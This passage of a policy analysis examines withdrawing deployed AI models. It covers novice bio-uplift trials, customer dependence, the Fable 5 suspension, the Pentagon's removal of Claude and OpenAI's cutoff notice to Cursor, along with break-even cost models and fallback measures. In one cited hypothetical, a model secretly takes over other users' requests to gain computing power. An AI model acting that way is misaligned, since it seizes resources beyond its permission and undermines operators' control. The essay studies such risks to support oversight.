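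This helps to explain why the model group did no better at assembling DNA, a task that depends heavily on choosing the right materials, and it means that lack of skill was only part of the problem. We still don't know how many more novices would succeed with today's models, because better advice doesn't guarantee a working experiment. Participants also didn't use some of the models' abilities. Forty per cent never uploaded a photograph, although by mid-2025 the best models were outperforming experts on the UK AI Security Institute's questions about images of laboratory problems.

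Better models could make withdrawal more valuable, since there would be more help to take away, but they could also make it less effective. A novice using a mediocre model may need 50 exchanges and several failed attempts to arrive at the right list of materials. With an excellent model, the novice may get the list in the first answer and save it, and would then no longer need the model for that step.

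Automation could also reduce the need for laboratory skill. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40 per cent. Someone who relied on such a system would lose all of its help when access ended, and the laboratory's owner could end access as easily as the model's provider could. A withdrawal would probably interrupt this kind of dangerous biology more completely than any other.

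Users can also keep transcripts of their coaching. A novice who had sent 850 prompts would have a long record of mistakes and suggested corrections, and could pass it to others. The record is more useful for common failures than for unusual ones, because it covers only the questions and photographs already submitted. It becomes more useful if the novice gives it to an open-weight model that can apply the old advice to a new problem.

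*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) makes a different objection, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience gives weak protection with or without AI. This judgement rests on the SecureBio team's roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience. The Cambridge trial partly supports it. Within eight weeks, 55 per cent of the internet group learned to grow human cells, a skill people have traditionally learned from a mentor, but far fewer could do everything the core sequence required.

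The most serious objection concerns people who already have nearly all the skill they need. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an Effective Altruism Forum reply to the trial, argues that measuring novices is probably the wrong way to judge the gravest risks, and that uplift to experts matters more. In the five-step model, these people are the specialists with one weak step. They are far fewer than novices, and most would never want to hurt anyone. But one who did might need only a handful of answers, and the questions would look like ordinary research.

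No laboratory trial as large as the Cambridge one has tested experts, so nobody knows how often a single missing answer holds them back. When one does, a provider would have to refuse the question the first time the expert asked it, because the expert would no longer need the model by the time anyone had reason to withdraw it.

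## Dependence among customers and users

Withdrawing a hosted model interrupts the work of the people who rely on it, most of whom mean no harm. The longer they have relied on it, the more disruptive this is likely to be. An old deployment can therefore be harder to reverse than a new one, even if the provider has the same control over both.

People can depend on a model in at least four ways.

| Dependence | How it builds up | What withdrawal costs |
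|---|---|---|
| Technical | Developers fit prompts, tests and tools to one model | Rebuilding and retesting the software |
| Contractual | A company sells a service that runs on another company's model | A worse service, or renegotiation from a weak position |
| Loss of skill | People stop doing a task themselves, or never learn it | Slower or worse work until they learn |
| Emotional | People grow attached to a model's manner | Distress that a more capable model may not relieve |

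Technical dependence is easy to underestimate because a programmer can change the model's name in a program within a minute. But a prompt that works well with one model may work less well with another, and small differences in accuracy compound over many steps. Suppose a program uses a model for ten steps in a row, and errors are independent. If the model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, the program finishes correctly about 90 per cent of the time. With a replacement that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, that falls to about 60 per cent.

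### Three days of Fable 5

Customers had used Claude Fable 5 for only three days when Anthropic withdrew it under the June 2026 order, so few can have built much on it. They then went 19 days without it, or longer if they used it through a cloud platform.

*Anthropic Pulled Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on a programmers' website, describes how one developer moved automated work from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8 without any project stalling. The post is a single anecdote and not a careful one, since it mentions six days of use. But the account is plausible, because someone who adopted Fable 5 on Tuesday probably still had code on Friday that worked with an older model.

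Customers had to make that move themselves. Anthropic had built an automatic fallback to Opus 4.8, but describes it as a response to requests that Fable 5's classifiers block. When the company switched off the whole model, Simon Willison's script received an error message that recommended Opus 4.8. A program that wasn't written to try another model after an error would have stopped working.

Customers who upgraded their plans between 9 and 14 June may have been able to claim a partial refund if they cancelled by 20 June, according to the website Tech Jack Solutions, which cites user reports and press coverage. The offer is unconfirmed, and Anthropic's support pages describe payments as generally non-refundable. Even if the offer was real, it would have excluded anyone who kept the plan and waited for Fable 5 to return.

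McCann (2026) writes in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* that European and Asia-Pacific businesses had no recourse during the suspension. When Fable 5 returned, its new classifier sent harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8 more often. From 8 July, subscribers had to pay for Fable 5 with usage credits, and accounts that had not activated credits could not use it. A team that had planned its work around the model in June therefore had to check its software and budget in July.

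### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The US government's removal of Claude in 2026 better shows what happens when a model has become part of people's daily work. Ma (2026) reports in *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* that President Trump ordered the removal on 27 February, after Anthropic refused to compromise on military use of its models. The company wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

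According to PBS, most agencies had to stop using Claude immediately, but the Pentagon got six months because military platforms already relied on it. FedScoop reports that any agency using Claude "at various levels" got the six months. Civilian uses included writing analytical reports at the Commerce Department and a trial of coding assistance at a national laboratory. In early March, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also restricted what military contractors could use.

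In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on classified networks, said that installing a different model was simple. But staff had to disconnect Claude from each piece of software separately, and any replacement needed security approval before it could run on a classified system. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office on such a system takes months.

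Contractors expected replacing Claude at the Pentagon to take a long time. In Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), the head of the security company RunSafe estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir's Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, used prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software as well as replace the model.

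Some staff went back to querying large datasets by hand in Excel. A Pentagon technologist said that colleagues were delaying the change because they were still using Claude to create automated workflows, so dependence was growing in some offices after the order to end it. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to go slowly, betting on a settlement before the deadline. Contractors had to choose between moving quickly to a rival and removing Claude in a way they could reverse.

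According to Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon*, an internal Pentagon memo then let units apply to keep Claude beyond six months for mission-critical work with "no viable alternative". Units had to submit a plan for reducing the risk and get senior leaders' approval. The memo prioritised removing Claude from the most sensitive systems, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defence.

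Contractors had 180 days to certify that they had complied. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, said most suppliers would find it very hard to show that they had removed Anthropic from their whole supply chain. They might not know, for example, whether their software contained open-source code from Anthropic.

By September the migration was nearly finished. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, describes it as fast-tracked and reports early use of other companies' models adapted for the military. In August a judge in California sided with Anthropic over the government's broader restrictions. But on 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports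 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products entirely, eight months after the designation.

Eight months is longer than Trump allowed but shorter than the 12 to 18 months that the head of RunSafe had predicted. Many of the people who warned of a difficult transition liked Claude or sold services connected with it, so they may have overstated the problem. The change may still have been expensive, however, and although the Pentagon says it has stopped using Claude, some contractors may not have.

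### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

A company can also depend on a model through a contract that its own customers never see. Cursor is a code editor that lets programmers choose among models from several developers. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with models and proposed 12 November as the final day.

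OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says that its contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to follow its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI gave Cursor the longest notice the contract allowed, but would not supply it with future models, including Astra.

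When SpaceX first secured an option to buy Cursor, analysts warned that OpenAI and Anthropic might restrict Cursor's access to their models, as had happened to another coding tool, Windsurf, according to daily.dev's summary of an InfoWorld article. The analysts advised business customers to demand contract clauses covering a change of ownership.

The notice threatened Cursor less than it would have a few months earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that Cursor already offered Grok 4.5, a model it had released jointly with its new owner. Programmers who preferred OpenAI's models had more to lose, because they could keep using them in the editor with their own API keys but would have to pay OpenAI's standard prices.

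European law gave these programmers little help. Since September 2025, cloud customers in the EU have had the right to leave a provider on two months' notice and move their data within 30 days. It is unclear whether access to a hosted model counts as a cloud service under these rules. Even if it does, the rules protect customers who want to leave, and Cursor's users wanted to stay.

The cutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies announced a new agreement on 2 December, under which Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, would offer all the GPT-6 models, including Astra. This gave it more access than it had before the notice.

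OpenAI said the agreement strengthened the protections on how people could use its models and their outputs, and credited technical progress by both companies. It published no details of the protections. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* adds that neither company disclosed the financial terms. Clubic repeats speculation by TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock market listing. The public evidence doesn't show whether the new protections prevent misuse, in which case OpenAI got what it wanted from the threat, or are weak, in which case a popular product proved too valuable to cut off.

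### Lost skills and attachment

People who give a task to a model may fail to learn how to do it themselves, or may lose a skill they already had. The Turkish pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot later scored 17 per cent lower than classmates who had practised without one. This is evidence of a failure to learn, but it can't show whether experienced workers lose their skills. The Pentagon staff who returned to Excel evidently still knew how to work without Claude, although one official called the change wasteful.

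An organisation can lose a skill even if none of its staff forget anything. Suppose a fifth of the people in an office leave each year, and their replacements learn to do a task only with a model. After n years, the share of staff who have ever done it by hand is

0.8ⁿ,

which is 80 per cent after one year, 51 per cent after three and 33 per cent after five. Withdrawing the model in the first year would slow the office down. By the fifth year, most of the staff would need training before they could do the task at all.

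People also develop skills that apply only to one model, so those who know it best and have built the most around it have the most to relearn when it is replaced. Pentagon staff had learned by trial and error which of Claude's answers needed a second look, according to Scientific American. After a replacement arrives, they may keep checking for Claude's mistakes and miss new ones. Kahn worries about a slightly higher risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, in the early stages. If this prediction is right, even a more accurate replacement could cause more undetected errors at first.

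Emotional attachment is harder to deal with because the user may want a particular model, not just a working substitute. Some of the people who protested GPT-4o's removal missed its warmth, which GPT-5 did not replace. OpenAI's later attempt to make newer models warmer was reasonable, but it risks recreating the attachment.

Those protests show that some users cared a great deal about GPT-4o, but not how many were attached to it or how they fared afterwards. Users who were relieved or indifferent had no reason to protest, and someone who enjoyed GPT-4o's style for brainstorming may have complained as loudly as someone who relied on it for company.

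Longer notice clearly helps a company that has to test new software, but its effect on an attached user is uncertain. It gives the person time to find other support. But if the model is harming the person by encouraging dependence, longer notice also prolongs the harm. A provider withdrawing such a model might do better to shorten the notice and offer human help to the users who seem most distressed. It would have to look for those users before announcing the date.

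### Whether dependence deters withdrawal

O'Brien and colleagues argue that developers will become less willing to withdraw models as more customers build on them, especially for sensitive uses. Any shutdown can lead to lost customers and legal claims, and shareholders and possibly even regulators may also press the developer to keep the model running.

The argument becomes clearer with a simple decision rule. Suppose a warning suggests that a model will cause harm H with probability p, and withdrawing it would prevent that harm at a cost of C. Withdrawal is worthwhile if pH is greater than C, or

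p > C/H.

If H is $100 million and withdrawing the model in its first week costs $1 million, withdrawal breaks even at a 1 per cent chance of harm. If so many customers rely on the model two years later that withdrawal costs $40 million, the break-even chance rises to 40 per cent. A warning that would have justified an immediate shutdown at launch may then lead only to further investigation.

Some of this reluctance is justified. If a hospital needs the model, interrupting its work is a real harm and belongs in C. But a developer will also count revenue that goes to a rival, which is a loss to the company and not to society. The developer may also undercount H if most victims are strangers who can't easily sue. It is therefore likely to demand stronger evidence than an impartial person would, and the gap will probably grow with the product's revenue.

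The early shutdowns of Tay and Galactica fit this argument but are a weak test of it. Both products were new and had embarrassed their owners, so we can't tell how much the lack of dependent customers mattered. Fable 5 is also a weak test, because it was only three days old and Anthropic was obeying an order backed by penalties.

Testing the argument properly would require evidence of how developers treat dangerous models that customers have used for a long time. The closest cases all fit the argument. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after users protested, and it first postponed and then cancelled its cutoff of Cursor. Even in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, the government gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude. Anthropic also wanted to avoid a sudden break. KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as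 saying that soldiers should not be "deprived of important tools in the middle of major combat operations".

But the developer had not concluded in any of these cases that the model was too dangerous to leave in service. OpenAI was replacing GPT-4o with a newer product, and its quarrel with SpaceX was about trust. The Pentagon objected to the limits on what it could do with Claude. Delay looked fairly safe to everyone who agreed to it, so we can't infer from these cases how long a developer would wait if people's lives were at risk.

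OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o's faulty April 2025 update within days, even though ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. Customers who rely on a product may tolerate a quick change if the replacement is acceptable, and few had yet built anything on the new version. Dependence may therefore be less of an obstacle to rolling back an update than to withdrawing a model.

### Reducing the cost of withdrawal

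O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers require customers to keep a fallback, particularly in critical infrastructure. Opus 4.8 was a good fallback for Fable 5 because it was already running and the order did not cover it. But an older model from the same developer won't always be available. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a model secretly takes over other users' requests to get more computing power, and the company refuses to bring back any earlier version until it knows whether that version could do the same.

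A fallback can also fail for ordinary technical reasons. For example, if it accepts less text at once than the original model, it will reject the longest prompts. The customer can discover such failures only by testing, and has to test again whenever either model changes.

Using several suppliers protects a customer when one developer loses all its models or ends a contract. When the Pentagon banned Claude, the defence contractor Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models. The company had an incentive to play down the effects, but its reasoning is sound. After the Fable 5 suspension, Alex Szabo, a company founder whom McCann quotes, said: "A frontier model can now go dark on a government's word". He advised customers to plan a second model into their contracts.

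Many customers will still find it too expensive to keep a second model ready. Suppose a company spends $24,000 a year to keep one tested and ready, and loses $5,000 for each day without a model. If it could switch after one day of a 19-day suspension, it would avoid 18 days of losses, or $90,000. The second model therefore saves money on average only if the chance of such a suspension is above 27 per cent a year. A small software company may reasonably take the risk, but a hospital should not, because a day's interruption there could cost far more than $5,000.

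Easier switching reduces the harm a withdrawal does to customers, but it also puts more of the developer's revenue at risk, because a customer who can move to a rival in an afternoon may never come back. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could share such losses through a mutual fund like those shipowners use, with rules to stop members from abusing it. They also suggest penalties for companies that fail to withdraw a dangerous model promptly. Either measure would bring the developer's incentives closer to society's interests.

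Contracts can also remove some of the pressure. A provider that has promised to keep a model available for a minimum share of the time may feel obliged to restore it before it is safe, so O'Brien and colleagues advise including emergency exceptions in those promises. They also advise agreeing on compensation in advance, perhaps credits for individual subscribers and money for businesses that lose income. This would have spared Fable 5's customers from relying on rumours about refunds. But a contract mostly decides who pays for an interruption and doesn't keep a customer's product working, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that some customers will ignore a requirement to have a backup.

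Exempting critical users lets a developer act against everyone else sooner. This makes sense when the danger comes from people misusing the model, because an emergency service is unlikely to be among them, though an attacker might break into its account. The exemption is much harder to justify when the model itself is faulty. In the hypothetical case of the model that takes over other users' requests, an automatic shutdown spares a few essential customers, but about 15 per cent of the answers they receive are still unrelated to their requests, so staff have to shut the model down for them as well.

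Exemptions can also weaken the incentive to prepare. Turner expected "a flurry of waiver requests" after the Pentagon's memo, and a unit confident of getting one has little reason to pay for a replacement. The Pentagon sensibly required a risk plan and senior approval. An AI developer could go further by giving each exemption an expiry date and requiring the customer to show, before the model is withdrawn, that it can work without the model for a day.
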